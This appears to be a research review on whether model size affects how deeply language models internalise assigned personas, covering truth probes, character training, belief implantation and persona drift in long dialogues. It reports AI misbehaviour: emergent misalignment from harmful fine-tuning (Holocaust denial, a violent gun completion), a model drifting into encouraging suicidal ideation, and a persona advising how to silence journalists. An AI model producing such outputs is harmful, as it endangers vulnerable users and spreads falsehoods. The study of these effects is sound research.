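# Model size and role-play: do smaller language models take on assigned characters more deeply than larger ones?

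## What is claimed about model size and assigned roles?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write as almost any character a user or developer assigns them, such as a surgeon, a historical figure or a villain from a novel. Researchers call the assigned character a persona or role. Models differ enormously in size, and some people claim that size affects how a model takes on a role. They say a small model half believes it is the character until something breaks it out of the role, while a large model knows it is playing a part.

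A case from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, makes the question concrete. Asked plainly, a model answers that the Earth goes round the Sun. When a user tells it to be Aristotle, the same model answers that the Sun goes round the Earth. Either the role has changed something in what the model treats as true, or the model is producing Aristotle's lines and nothing else has moved. The sentence about the Sun would come out the same in both cases, so it can't settle the matter. (Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for what their tests measure, and the word carries no more than that in what follows.)

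The claim about size bundles together four statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Readiness: small models adopt a role more readily than large ones.
2. Depth: small models take the role in more deeply, so that it reaches what they treat as true and reason from.
3. Brittleness: what small models take in gives way easily, for instance under a challenge or a change of wording.
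4. Performance: large models produce the character's lines for an audience, while their own representation of the facts stays as it was.

### How a model comes to have a character

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Sturgeon and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and repeated the key ones on Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion. "Small" has no fixed cutoff. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) covers models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so 14 billion is large in that study, while hobbyists who run role-play models on their own computers consider 12 billion small. Many developers of commercial models don't publish the number, so their models can only be ranked by size within a series.

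Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Doing this well requires some grasp of who is writing. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in its account of the "persona selection model" (2026) that the result resembles an actor or author with a huge repertoire of characters. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to answer as one default character, the helpful AI assistant. Any assigned role has to replace this character or be layered on top of it. The model can also move away from the default without being assigned a role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, in which Llama 3.3 70B moved further and further from the assistant character until it encouraged suicidal ideation. Movement away from the default character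 or an assigned one is called persona drift.

There are four common ways to give a model a persona. The lightest is a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues print a Darwin prompt that sets the scene in Victorian England in about 1882, requires a modest, hedging prose style, rules out any knowledge of DNA, and forbids the model to mention that it is an AI. A model that denies being an AI under such a prompt is following the developer's instructions, so the denial is poor evidence of how deeply it has taken on the character.

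A second way is to leave the character unnamed and begin the conversation with questions and first-person answers about someone's life, from which the model infers who is speaking. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, found that Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after only five to ten harmless biographical facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec applied the method to nine personas and thirteen models, and the rate of identity adoption passed 50% within three to ten facts. The number of facts needed is a natural measure of how readily a model adopts a character, though it also depends on the character. When Sturgeon and colleagues supplied 32 facts, adoption averaged only 50.4%, because famous figures reached 80 to 100% while some obscure ones stayed at zero. Large models may adopt characters more readily because they have wider knowledge,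 and a model is unlikely to adopt the identity of someone it has no information about.

The other two methods alter the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on sample conversations in the character's voice; Sturgeon and colleagues used 300 question-and-answer pairs per persona, written by another model. Character training has more stages. In Open Character Training, the version they tested, a researcher writes a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview, and a teacher model answers questions in line with it. The student model is then trained towards those answers and away from its own off-character ones, and finally trained on self-descriptions written in character.

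Differences in how a persona is created are easy to mistake for effects of model size. Berczi, replying to a reader's comment, wrote that personas from examples in context are largely role-play, because models infer that the user wants a character, whereas early experiments suggest that fine-tuned personas are "realized" to a larger degree. A small model fine-tuned for role-play may well seem to take on a character more deeply than a large commercial model given only a prompt, even if size has no effect.

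### Where the claim comes from

The claim seems to have no clear origin. No well-known paper or essay appears to make all four parts of it together. The parts circulate separately, and several remarks from the same circles suggest the opposite.

Some claims come from role-play communities. MegaNova's *The Best AI Models for Roleplay and Storytelling*, a vendor's blog post, reports that models of 8 to 12 billion parameters have become popular for how well they keep a character's voice over a long chat. But a user on a model page of BeaverAI, a community that shares such models, complains that 12-billion-parameter models usually feel shallow or incoherent, and praises the one under discussion as an exception. Another user there praised the model for feeling bigger than it was. These are impressions without a controlled comparison, and they concern the quality of the acting rather than how deeply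 a model takes on a character. The page for *Stagehand 12 old*, a 12-billion-parameter role-play model, comes closer to describing depth. Its maker writes that the model doesn't understand being an assistant except as one more character to play, and attributes this to training it from a base model, which had only been through pretraining. A much larger base model might well behave the same way.

The closest researchers come to claiming that smaller models take on characters more deeply is a remark in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, which measured how far a persona changes a model's accuracy on various tasks. Within the Qwen2.5 family, personas continued to affect instruction-following at every size, while the reasoning of larger models became "increasingly invariant to persona interventions". Accuracy on reasoning tasks measures skill, however,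 and a model could solve a puzzle equally well in and out of character and still treat the character's errors as true. The result therefore doesn't establish that larger models change their manner but keep their judgement. *Principled Personas* (2025) concludes that larger models are not reliably more robust to personas, though they may adapt better to ones that suit the task.

One possible reason that smaller models might take on roles more deeply is that larger models may have a firmer default character. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024), in *Personality at Scale*, gave models psychometric tests and found that larger ones showed steadier and more socially desirable traits as the assistant. If so, an assigned role has more to displace and might remain superficial. But we can't infer from a model's steadiness as the assistant how it behaves as Aristotle.

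The "audience" part draws on a different idea, that larger models are better at working out what the person they are talking to wants. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) compares subtle role-play to "demand characteristics", the cues from which participants in a psychology experiment guess what the experimenter expects. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* also provides some evidence that size affects how models represent being tested. But registering a test is very different from playing a role for the tester's benefit, and neither work argues that one leads to the other.

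### Why following a role and believing it can come apart

Persona adherence is how closely a model's outputs match its assigned role. Internalisation is a change beyond the outputs, in what the model represents as true, defends under challenge and reasons from. A model can adhere closely to a role while internalising little of it. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the assigned figure in 100% of its replies to questions about details such as name and birthplace, and Qwen 3 8B did so in 96.3%. But in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests of the models' internal states, prompting barely changed what registered as true.

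Sturgeon and colleagues report an exchange in which a model fine-tuned as Darwin states that the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, fills all of space. When the user objects that many experts disagree, the model confesses, still in Darwin's voice, that he is no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. A model can therefore stay in character while backing down from the beliefs that come with the role, so a claim that a role is "brittle" needs to specify which of the two is meant.

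Poor adherence to a role may only show a lack of skill. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 14 billion parameters, on a role-play benchmark called CharacterEval. The larger model had a higher average score under all five methods tested, by 0.16 to 0.41 points, and scored higher on in-character behaviour each time. The smaller model's lower scores show that it was worse at role-play, not that it had recognised the role as an act.

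Adherence to a role includes both identifying as the character and acting like it, and a model can do the first without the second. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used four methods to make GPT-4.1 play Voldemort. All four versions introduced themselves by that name, so a test that only asked "Who are you?" would have scored them alike. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples in context refused to help, while the system-prompt version advised turning the populace against the journalists. *ANIMASK* (2026), which replays frozen stories with model-played characters, makes a similar distinction between the persona, which fixes who the character is, and the model's own defaults, which govern how far the character will go.

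### What each part predicts

Four kinds of test recur in the research, and each part of the claim has consequences for all of them.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tests long conversations by cutting dialogues off at several lengths and placing each fragment before a set of test questions, which shows any loss of the role over time. In tests of challenged statements, researchers attribute one of the character's false claims to the model and then object to it, as in the Darwin exchange. In moral questionnaires, a model rates the same questions under many personas. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) separates how much the answers differ between personas, which bears on depth, from how much they vary when one persona answers repeatedly, which bears on brittleness. Questions about being an AI range from a casual enquiry to Personascope's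 explicit request to "step out of any character you may have been playing".

| Part of the claim | Long conversation | Challenged statement | Moral questionnaire | Question about being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Small models are in character from the first turns, on a thinner prompt | Small models voice the character's false claims more often to begin with | Even a sparse persona moves small models' answers | Small models give the character's name at the first asking |
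| Depth | The role colours small models' work on unrelated tasks | Small models reason from the false claim and represent it as more nearly true | Small models' answers differ widely between personas | Small models claim to be human even when the user sincerely asks |
| Brittleness | Small models lose the role as the turns add up | Small models withdraw the claim after one objection | Small models' answers vary when the same persona repeats the test | Small models' answers flip with the wording |
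| Performance | Large models keep the role while the user wants it and drop it on request | Large models defend or retract as the scene requires, with no change in what they represent as true | Large models' answers fit the character and return to the default outside the role | Large models stay in character within a story and admit to being an AI when the question is sincere |

The table's claims about depth and brittleness are in tension. Defending a claim under challenge is one sign of internalisation, so a small model that gives up its claim at the first objection fails part of the test for depth. It can be both deep and brittle only if the depth shows in what it represents as true and reasons from before anyone objects. Supporting the whole claim therefore requires evidence from inside the model or from its reasoning, rather than from what it says when pressed.

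Performing for an audience is harder to establish, because good instruction-following predicts much of the same behaviour. A large model that drops its role on request may just be following the instruction. To show that a model is performing, an experiment would have to keep the role and instructions fixed while changing the cues about who is watching or why.

The wording of a question can also change the result. For personas that the Personascope team tied to special tags in the prompt, models acknowledged what they were doing at a measured rate of 0.95 with leading questions and 0.45 with open ones. A comparison that words the question differently for small and large models could produce a gap of that size even if model size had no effect.

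## Does a role change what a model holds true, and does size matter?

Sturgeon and colleagues provide the most direct test of depth because they measured what happens inside a model while it plays a character, as well as what it writes. They repeated their key Llama 3.3 70B tests on Qwen 3 8B, which allows a comparison between a large model and a small one, although they weren't studying size.

Prompts and light fine-tuning changed very little in either model. Heavier training changed more, and on most measures it changed the larger model more, the opposite of what we would expect if smaller models took on characters more deeply. But the difference between the two models shrinks or disappears under another scoring method, and two models from different families can't establish a trend.

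### Characters whose errors are on record

To find out whether a role has changed what a model holds true, researchers need to know what the character believed. Sturgeon and colleagues remark that nobody really knows what Voldemort thinks is true, so they chose personas from history. Ten of their 15 main personas are real people from roughly the past 2,400 years, including Thucydides, Machiavelli, Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer, added because a famous individual may have disagreed with their contemporaries.

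For each persona, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote several sets of 120 short statements, two of which are used in the main comparison. "Era-believed" statements are false, but the figure would probably have accepted them. One of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light. "Era-false" statements are also false, and the figure would have known it. One of Darwin's is that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both sets cover the same topics. If playing a Victorian only weakened the model's internal distinction between true and false, both sets should shift together. If the model had adopted Darwin's view of the world, the aether statement should start to register as true while the Sun statement did not shift.

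Another set contains statements that are true today but that the figure would have rejected, such as continental drift in Darwin's case. A model that had really absorbed the figure's worldview should also treat these statements as false.

### How to score what a model treats as true

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. Sturgeon and colleagues built one by running 800 true and 800 false statements through the original model and fitting a logistic regression, which finds the weighting of the activations that best separates the two groups. The probe gives any new statement a score, which is higher the more its activations resemble those of true statements. At one layer of Llama, "the Sun is larger than the Moon" scores about +2, while some falsehoods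 that people believed in a past era score below −7.

Raw scores like these aren't comparable between models, or even between layers of one model. To compare them, the researchers put them on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_F}{\mu_T - \mu_F}$$

Here $s$ is the statement's raw score, $\mu_F$ is the mean score of statements known to be false, and $\mu_T$ is the mean score of statements known to be true. A calibrated score of 0 means the statement's raw score equals the mean for false statements, and a score of 1 means it equals the mean for true ones.

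In this invented example, false statements have a mean score of −4 in the original model, true statements have a mean of +4, and the aether statement scores −3.2. Its calibrated score is (−3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.10. After researchers fine-tune the model to play Darwin, the means are −5 and +5 and the aether statement scores −3, so its calibrated score is (−3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.20. The increase of 0.10 is the statement's "lift". The statement has moved a tenth of the distance from a typical falsehood to a typical truth, but is still much closer to the falsehood.

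Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", which is the change in era-believed statements minus the change in era-false ones. To continue with the invented numbers, if the statement about the Sun had dropped from 0.10 to 0.04, the gap would be 0.10 − (−0.06) = 0.16. The gap can be positive even when the lift is negative. If the aether statement had dropped from 0.10 to 0.08 and the Sun statement from 0.10 to 0.00, the lift would be −0.02 and the gap +0.08.

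Something like this happened with system prompts on Llama, where raw scores fell for every kind of statement in the paper's breakdown, including obviously true ones. The gap was positive only because era-believed statements, the character's own errors, fell least, by 0.91 compared with 1.88 for era-false statements. These scores come from layer 30, where the researchers later found that their probe, trained on plain text, does no better than chance on text formatted as a chat. At layer 56, where the probe does work, the gap from system prompts is still positive, at 0.86 raw points. A protection gap therefore shows that a role has had some selective effect, but not that the model has come to treat the character's errors as true.

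### Whether the model stands by a claim and reasons from it

A probe score alone is weak evidence of anything like belief, since a model that has internalised a claim should also defend it and reason from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied this three-part standard to implanted facts, and Sturgeon and colleagues adapted it to characters by adding two behavioural tests to the probe.

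In the challenge test, where the fine-tuned Darwin backed down over the aether, the user objects to a false claim that the researchers attribute to the model. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classifies the reply as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or incoherent. The generalisation test also starts from a false claim attributed to the model, but the user then asks a question whose answer depends on it. After the statement about the aether, for example, the user might ask whether light could cross a perfect vacuum. The judge decides whether the answer fits the earlier claim.

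Because the researchers supply the claim, neither test shows what the model would have said on its own. In the generalisation test, a model may also answer consistently to keep the conversation coherent, without holding the claim true in any further sense. As a baseline, the original models defended no more than 3% of claims in any category, and reasoned consistently from no more than 13%, on the harmful falsehoods that Sturgeon and colleagues used elsewhere in the study.

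The behavioural tests partly agree with the probe. Llama models fine-tuned as historical figures defended statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below the mean about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for statements one standard deviation above it. The relationship held for 14 of the 15 personas, though the average correlation was only 0.21. The probe detects something that matters to behaviour, but whether a model defends a claim depends mostly on other factors.

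### Prompts and light fine-tuning barely reach either model

After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the character's false beliefs rose by 0.05 on the calibrated scale in Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.04 in Qwen 3 8B. Llama defended them 14.2% of the time and Qwen 17.3%. In the generalisation test, Llama reasoned consistently from the false belief 34.5% of the time and Qwen 26.4%. Results varied more between personas than between the two models, with standard deviations of 11 to 17 percentage points, so they don't show a size effect in either direction.

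The effect was small but it wasn't noise. Llama defended only 0.5% of the era-false statements, which the figure would have rejected, so the fine-tuning had made it somewhat more willing to defend the character's mistakes. It was still much less committed to those mistakes than to true statements from the figure's era, which it defended 64.9% of the time.

The adoption checks show that the smaller model did take on the role, so its low score must have another explanation. After fine-tuning, 98.4% of Llama's replies and 98.7% of Qwen's identified with the figure. Sturgeon and colleagues also had a judge rate, from 0 to 100, how far answers to open questions expressed the character's outlook. Llama scored 59.0 and Qwen 58.8 with a system prompt, and 86.8 and 83.0 after fine-tuning. These results don't support the idea that small models adopt roles more readily, although identification was too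 close to 100% in both models to reveal much difference. Adoption is far from complete for personas built from biographical facts in context, but the researchers report those rates only for Llama.

One result from those biographical facts leans towards the original claim. On Qwen, the smaller model, only the character's own biography produced a positive protection gap. With facts about the other personas, or neutral facts from Wikipedia, the gap vanished or turned negative. On Llama, the larger model, other people's biographies produced a gap of 0.67 raw points, compared with 0.88 for the character's own. Much of the effect on Llama therefore came from having any historical life story in the context, whereas on Qwen it depended on the particular character. Someone could reasonably argue that the smaller model was responding more to the role itself.

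I wouldn't put much weight on this, for reasons that lie in the data.

Qwen's gap ranged from +4.03 for the Athenian chronicler to −1.55 for a Victorian spiritualist. On the calibrated scale, its gap for biographical facts was 0.033, about a thirtieth of the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth. The Llama scores come from layer 30, where the probe is unreliable on chat text.

### Open Character Training goes further, and mostly in the larger model

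Open Character Training, the multi-stage method built around a written constitution for the character, had a much stronger effect on behaviour. Llama defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time and Qwen 42%. The larger model remained selective, defending era-false statements only 13.5% of the time. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did. That is closer to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls realising a role, rather than merely playing it.

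Sturgeon and colleagues describe era-believed falsehoods as moving towards the true region in the probe results for Open Character Training, and give figures of +0.124 at layer 30 and +0.201 at layer 56 for Llama, and +0.089 for Qwen. These figures are protection gaps, so they cannot be compared directly with the lifts of 0.05 and 0.04 from light fine-tuning. The matching gaps for light fine-tuning are −0.029 for Llama at layer 56 and +0.047 for Qwen. The gap was therefore larger under Open Character Training than under light fine-tuning, by 0.23 in Llama, the larger model, and by 0.04 in Qwen, the smaller one.

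This apparently large effect of size depends on which probe does the scoring. Training can change how a model encodes truth, so the pattern that separated true from false statements in the original model may separate them less well afterwards. A probe retrained on the altered model follows this change, but it might also adapt to something other than truth, such as the topics that distinguish era-believed from era-false statements. Researchers can instead keep the original probe frozen, though it might miss a real change. The two probes differ a lot in Llama. After Open Character Training, the cosine similarity between the old and new truth directions averaged 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

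With the frozen probe, the gap was 0.04 in Llama and 0.05 in Qwen, and the larger model's advantage disappeared. In both models, Open Character Training even produced a smaller gap than light fine-tuning.

Sturgeon and colleagues have a good reply to this. They kept the original probe's direction but recalculated where 0 and 1 should lie in the trained model. The gap was then 0.39 in Llama and 0.08 in Qwen, which suggests that the frozen probe's main problem was calibration. They also removed from the activations the direction that best separates era-believed from era-false statements. 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so topic alone doesn't explain it. These checks make it likely that the training shifted what both models represent as true, and it probably shifted the larger one more. But the size of the difference is very uncertain, since the larger model's gap ranges from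 slightly below the smaller one's to nearly five times as large, depending on the scoring.

### Emergent misalignment

The study's deepest changes came from training that involved no historical character. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as reckless medical advice, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on harmful medical advice and added a version of Qwen 2.5 14B that Edward Turner and colleagues had already trained and released. Sturgeon's team then scored false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial and praise for dictators to simple geography errors.

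In all three models, Holocaust denial and similar historical falsehoods had the largest lift, followed by praise for the perpetrators of atrocities. Across those two categories, the internal representation of the falsehoods moved further in Llama, with an average lift of 0.28, than in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, with 0.15. Yet Llama gave misaligned answers to open questions less often, 6% of the time against 10% for Qwen.

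At face value, this is another result against the claim that small models take things in more deeply, but the third model complicates it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen had an average lift of 0.33, higher than Llama's, and gave misaligned answers 12.6% of the time. When the researchers scored all three models with frozen probes, the averages for the same two categories were nearly equal, at 0.49, 0.52 and 0.52 in order of size. In a separate comparison with about 7,000 training examples, the lifts were 0.44 for Llama and 0.29 for Qwen 3 8B. The smaller model's lift there matches the larger model's in the main results, so details of training and scoring can change the lift by as much as size supposedly does.

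Behaviour under challenge follows a similar pattern. Llama defended misaligned falsehoods 56% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 43%, but Llama also defended ordinary truths more often, 35% against 21%. The gap between the two rates is therefore 21 points in Llama, the larger model, and 22 in Qwen. The larger model had become more likely to defend claims in general, with no sign of a stronger commitment to the harmful ones in particular. Both models also defended mundane falsehoods at high rates, which suggests that much of what the challenge test measured was rigidity rather than a new view of the world.

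| Training | Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light persona fine-tuning | Lift of the character's false beliefs | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Light persona fine-tuning | Defends them under challenge | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| Light persona fine-tuning | Reasons consistently from them | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| Open Character Training | Protection gap, retrained probe | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Open Character Training | Protection gap, frozen probe | 0.04 | 0.05 |
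| Open Character Training | Defends the character's false beliefs | 62% | 42% |
| Harmful medical advice | Lift of historical falsehoods, retrained probe | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Harmful medical advice | Lift of historical falsehoods, frozen probe | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Harmful medical advice | Defends misaligned falsehoods | 56% | 43% |
| Harmful medical advice | Defends ordinary truths | 35% | 21% |
| Harmful medical advice | Gives misaligned answers | 6% | 10% |

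To test whether the medical advice had gone deeper than the characters only because it involved more training, Sturgeon and colleagues trained both models to play Ada Lovelace with the same recipe and number of examples. The character still had much less effect than the medical advice. With 4,000 examples, her false beliefs gained 0.07 in Qwen and lost 0.03 in Llama; with about 7,000, they lost 0.05 in Qwen and gained 0.17 in Llama. Qwen defended them 10% of the time after either amount of training, while Llama did so 1.7% of the time after the smaller amount and 3.3% after the larger. This is the study's clearest case of the smaller model, Qwen, defending a character's false beliefs more often than the larger one. However, it concerns one character and 120 replies per model, so the difference after the larger amount of training is 12 defended claims against 4.

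### What a comparison of two models can't show

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B differ in more than size. Different companies built them from different data, and their post-training, which may matter as much as size, also differed. Any of these differences could explain a gap between them. A proper test would compare several sizes of model from one family, with the same character training and scoring for each.

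The probe is another source of doubt because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, it may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to whether the model treats it as true. This matters a great deal for historical errors such as the aether. Serious physicists wrote about it for decades, so a model has encountered many confident discussions of it. If the probe partly measures plausibility, a larger model could show a greater shift just because it has learned more of that literature and training makes it more prominent.

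The researchers ruled out one version of this worry. They trained a separate probe to tell era-believed from era-false statements, and it was 95.2% accurate. In Llama, its direction was almost completely unrelated to the truth probe's, so the truth probe isn't merely detecting what the character would say. It could still be detecting plausibility in a wider sense, since a statement can be plausible without being something Darwin would have endorsed.

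### Implanted beliefs in models of many sizes

Slocum and colleagues come closer to a proper test of size, although they implanted isolated facts rather than characters. Their main method was to fine-tune a model on tens of thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained this way used the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven, and it usually kept defending the claim over four rounds of argument with another model.

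Researchers implanted six false facts in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. They report that the depth of belief stayed constant or increased with model size. Because the comparison includes several sizes within a family, differences between developers can't explain the result as easily as they can in a comparison between Llama and Qwen. This is the best evidence available that small models don't absorb false claims more deeply than large ones through training. It is less certain how far the result applies to characters, since a persona comes with a whole outlook, which a model can treat as somebody else's.

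Their results also bear on whether a belief can be both deep and brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that relied on it. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge tended to fail in this way, while more plausible ones held. Many of the errors of Thucydides or Darwin also contradict facts that a modern model has learned well. This may be why models retracted them so readily after light fine-tuning, and it suggests that a belief's brittleness could depend more on its content than on the size of the model.

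Slocum and colleagues got a result with prompting that seems at odds with the findings on historical personas. They had Claude write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible about a false fact and used the most effective one. On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard truth probe then classified most of the false claims as true and the correct ones as false. Persona prompts had a much weaker effect, probably because an instruction to be Darwin doesn't mention the aether, while a prompt arguing for a particular claim gives the model much more to go on. But the model abandoned the prompted beliefs when it faced scrutiny or a determined opponent. A probe can therefore classify a false claim as true in a large model that still drops the claim under pressure, a combination that the original claim attributes only to small models.

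The researchers also told the model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered direct questions as if the fact were true, but did poorly when they told it to examine its own reasoning. This test is probably their closest to ordinary role-play, and the result fits a model that is pretending and stops when asked for the truth.

One newer study offers a little support for the idea that larger models perform rather than believe. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to train models to accept false facts supplied in their prompts. Qwen3.6 27B, the largest of the three models in its comparison of families, went along with the false facts about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. But it went along without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, and the researchers attribute most of its apparent belief to "tag-following", presumably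 obedience to a marker attached to the facts. They single out Qwen for this pattern when comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B, but again the two models come from different families, and the Qwen model is much more recent.

### Emergent misalignment across a wider range of sizes

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure computer code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences on topics such as deception and violence. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model's secure-code version ended the friendship, while its insecure-code version described confronting the person with a gun. The difference in ratings between the two versions measured how far the effect of the insecure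 code had spread into general behaviour.

Larger models became more severely misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Only two of the open models were consistently affected, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned to some degree and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Larger models also lost more accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a correlation of 0.72. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here, though it measures models' answers and not what they represent internally.

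The correlation for code depends heavily on a few very large models. GPT-4o's size is unpublished, so its place in the ranking is an estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two open models with consistent effects, use only part of their network for each piece of text, but Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of their parameters. Training length may also contribute to the correlation. Misalignment generally appeared after a model had nearly mastered the coding task, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point by step 8 of 40 in one run. If large models learn the task sooner, a fixed training schedule would overtrain them more, which would look like greater susceptibility.

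The evidence is mixed for models under 200 billion parameters, which include most of those in the debate about role-play. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Dickson and colleagues, who found that larger models were less misaligned across a range of 1 to 32 billion parameters, although the result was not statistically significant. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who trained two sizes of Qwen3 on bad medical data. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so between 0 and 9% of the time. Both models belong to one family, so this comparison is harder to dismiss than the one between Llama and Qwen, and the larger model again changed more.

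## Do larger models keep an assigned character better?

How long a role lasts is a separate question from whether it changes what a model represents as true. Over long conversations, small models generally lose an assigned character sooner than large ones, at least within the same model family, which fits the claim that small models' roles are brittle. But large models lose the character too, and they drift towards the same default assistant character as the small ones. Some results that seem to show large models holding a role more firmly also measure something else, such as how steady a model's own defaults are.

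### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in dialogues of just over 100 rounds, each made up of one user message and one reply. Six were small and large models from three families: Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Llama-Nemotron with 8 and 49 billion. The seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google hasn't published. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model never to reveal that it was an AI, even if the user asked directly. For comparison, each model also went through the same dialogues without a persona.

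The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In the interviews, the user asked about the character's childhood, favourite books and hopes for the future. In the task conversations, the user made requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. Unlike these requests, the interview questions keep drawing the model back to the character.

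A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the character's background, how well it fitted the character's style, and how well it avoided slips such as mentioning that it came from a language model. All three ratings fell in both kinds of conversation. In the task conversations, they were significantly below their starting level by about round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. The early drop in task conversations matters much more in practice, because few users will reach those final rounds. These dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

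A model can keep sounding like Lestat in an interview even as it gets worse at answering questions that depend on who Lestat is. After each fragment of a dialogue, the researchers asked new questions about the character's past and expertise, and a judge compared the answers with reference answers. The models' win rate was significantly lower after every fragment than with no dialogue, and it did not differ significantly between interviews and task conversations.

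As the dialogues went on, the models reverted from their characters to the default assistant. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known profile and towards the scores of the same model without a persona. The researchers also searched for word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a persona. "Magnificent" was typical of Gemini as Gaston, and "As an AI" was typical of Gemini as itself. The characters' patterns became rarer and the default ones more common, and by the last round 41% fewer patterns distinguished the two.

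Every dialogue fit within its model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so the character description stayed in the input throughout. The researchers suggest that the growing dialogue weakens the description's effect.

### What size changes in a long dialogue

To estimate the effect of size, the researchers subtracted each score with no dialogue from the score after the full dialogue. For the fidelity ratings, a negative gap means the character has faded. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression to the gaps because some characters are easier to play than others and some model families are better at playing them, which an ordinary regression would not account for. The regression gives each pairing of character and family, such as Gaston in Gemma, its own starting level and estimates how the gap changes with size.

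Larger models lost less on all three measures of fidelity. For the first two measures, a positive coefficient means that the gap was closer to zero in larger models. The coefficient was 17.90 (95% confidence interval 12.86 to 22.95) for questions about the character and 13.76 (5.37 to 22.15) for ratings of replies within the dialogue. The third measure, personality, counts errors, so its negative coefficient of −4.61 (−8.56 to −0.65) also means that larger models lost less.

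These figures don't show how much fidelity a model gains when it doubles in size, because the regression sorts models into only three classes: the smallest in each family, the largest in each family, and Gemini. It uses a single coefficient for all three, so the step from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to a 27-billion-parameter one counts the same as the step from any large open model to Gemini. Placing Gemini in the top size class is also an assumption, and Gemini differs from the other models in more than size.

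The 30-billion-parameter Qwen is also hard to classify as a large model. It uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen it is compared with, so it can store more information but doesn't do more computation per token.

The larger model also tended to have the smaller gap in comparisons within families, which are more convincing because they don't depend on where Gemini belongs. It is still unclear what this advantage consists of. A persona prompt is a short instruction at the start of a text that grows to tens of thousands of words, and larger models may just be better at applying an instruction from far back. If so, they would keep equally well to an instruction unrelated to character, such as a rule to answer in French. The study didn't test this. In contrast to its result, Choi and colleagues reported more drift in larger models when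 two models talked to each other.

### Consistency can come from the default character

Earlier tests used single questions or short exchanges, and their results on the effect of size were mixed. Tosato and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models gave steadier answers to personality tests, which suggested that larger models would also keep assigned characters more steadily. But when the group later tested models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers still varied substantially, and a detailed persona sometimes increased the variation. PersonaGym, a 2024 benchmark by Samuel and colleagues, scored models on 200 personas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only about 3% better than the much weaker GPT-3.5, and in a later version of the paper GPT-4.1 scored the same as Llama 3 8B.

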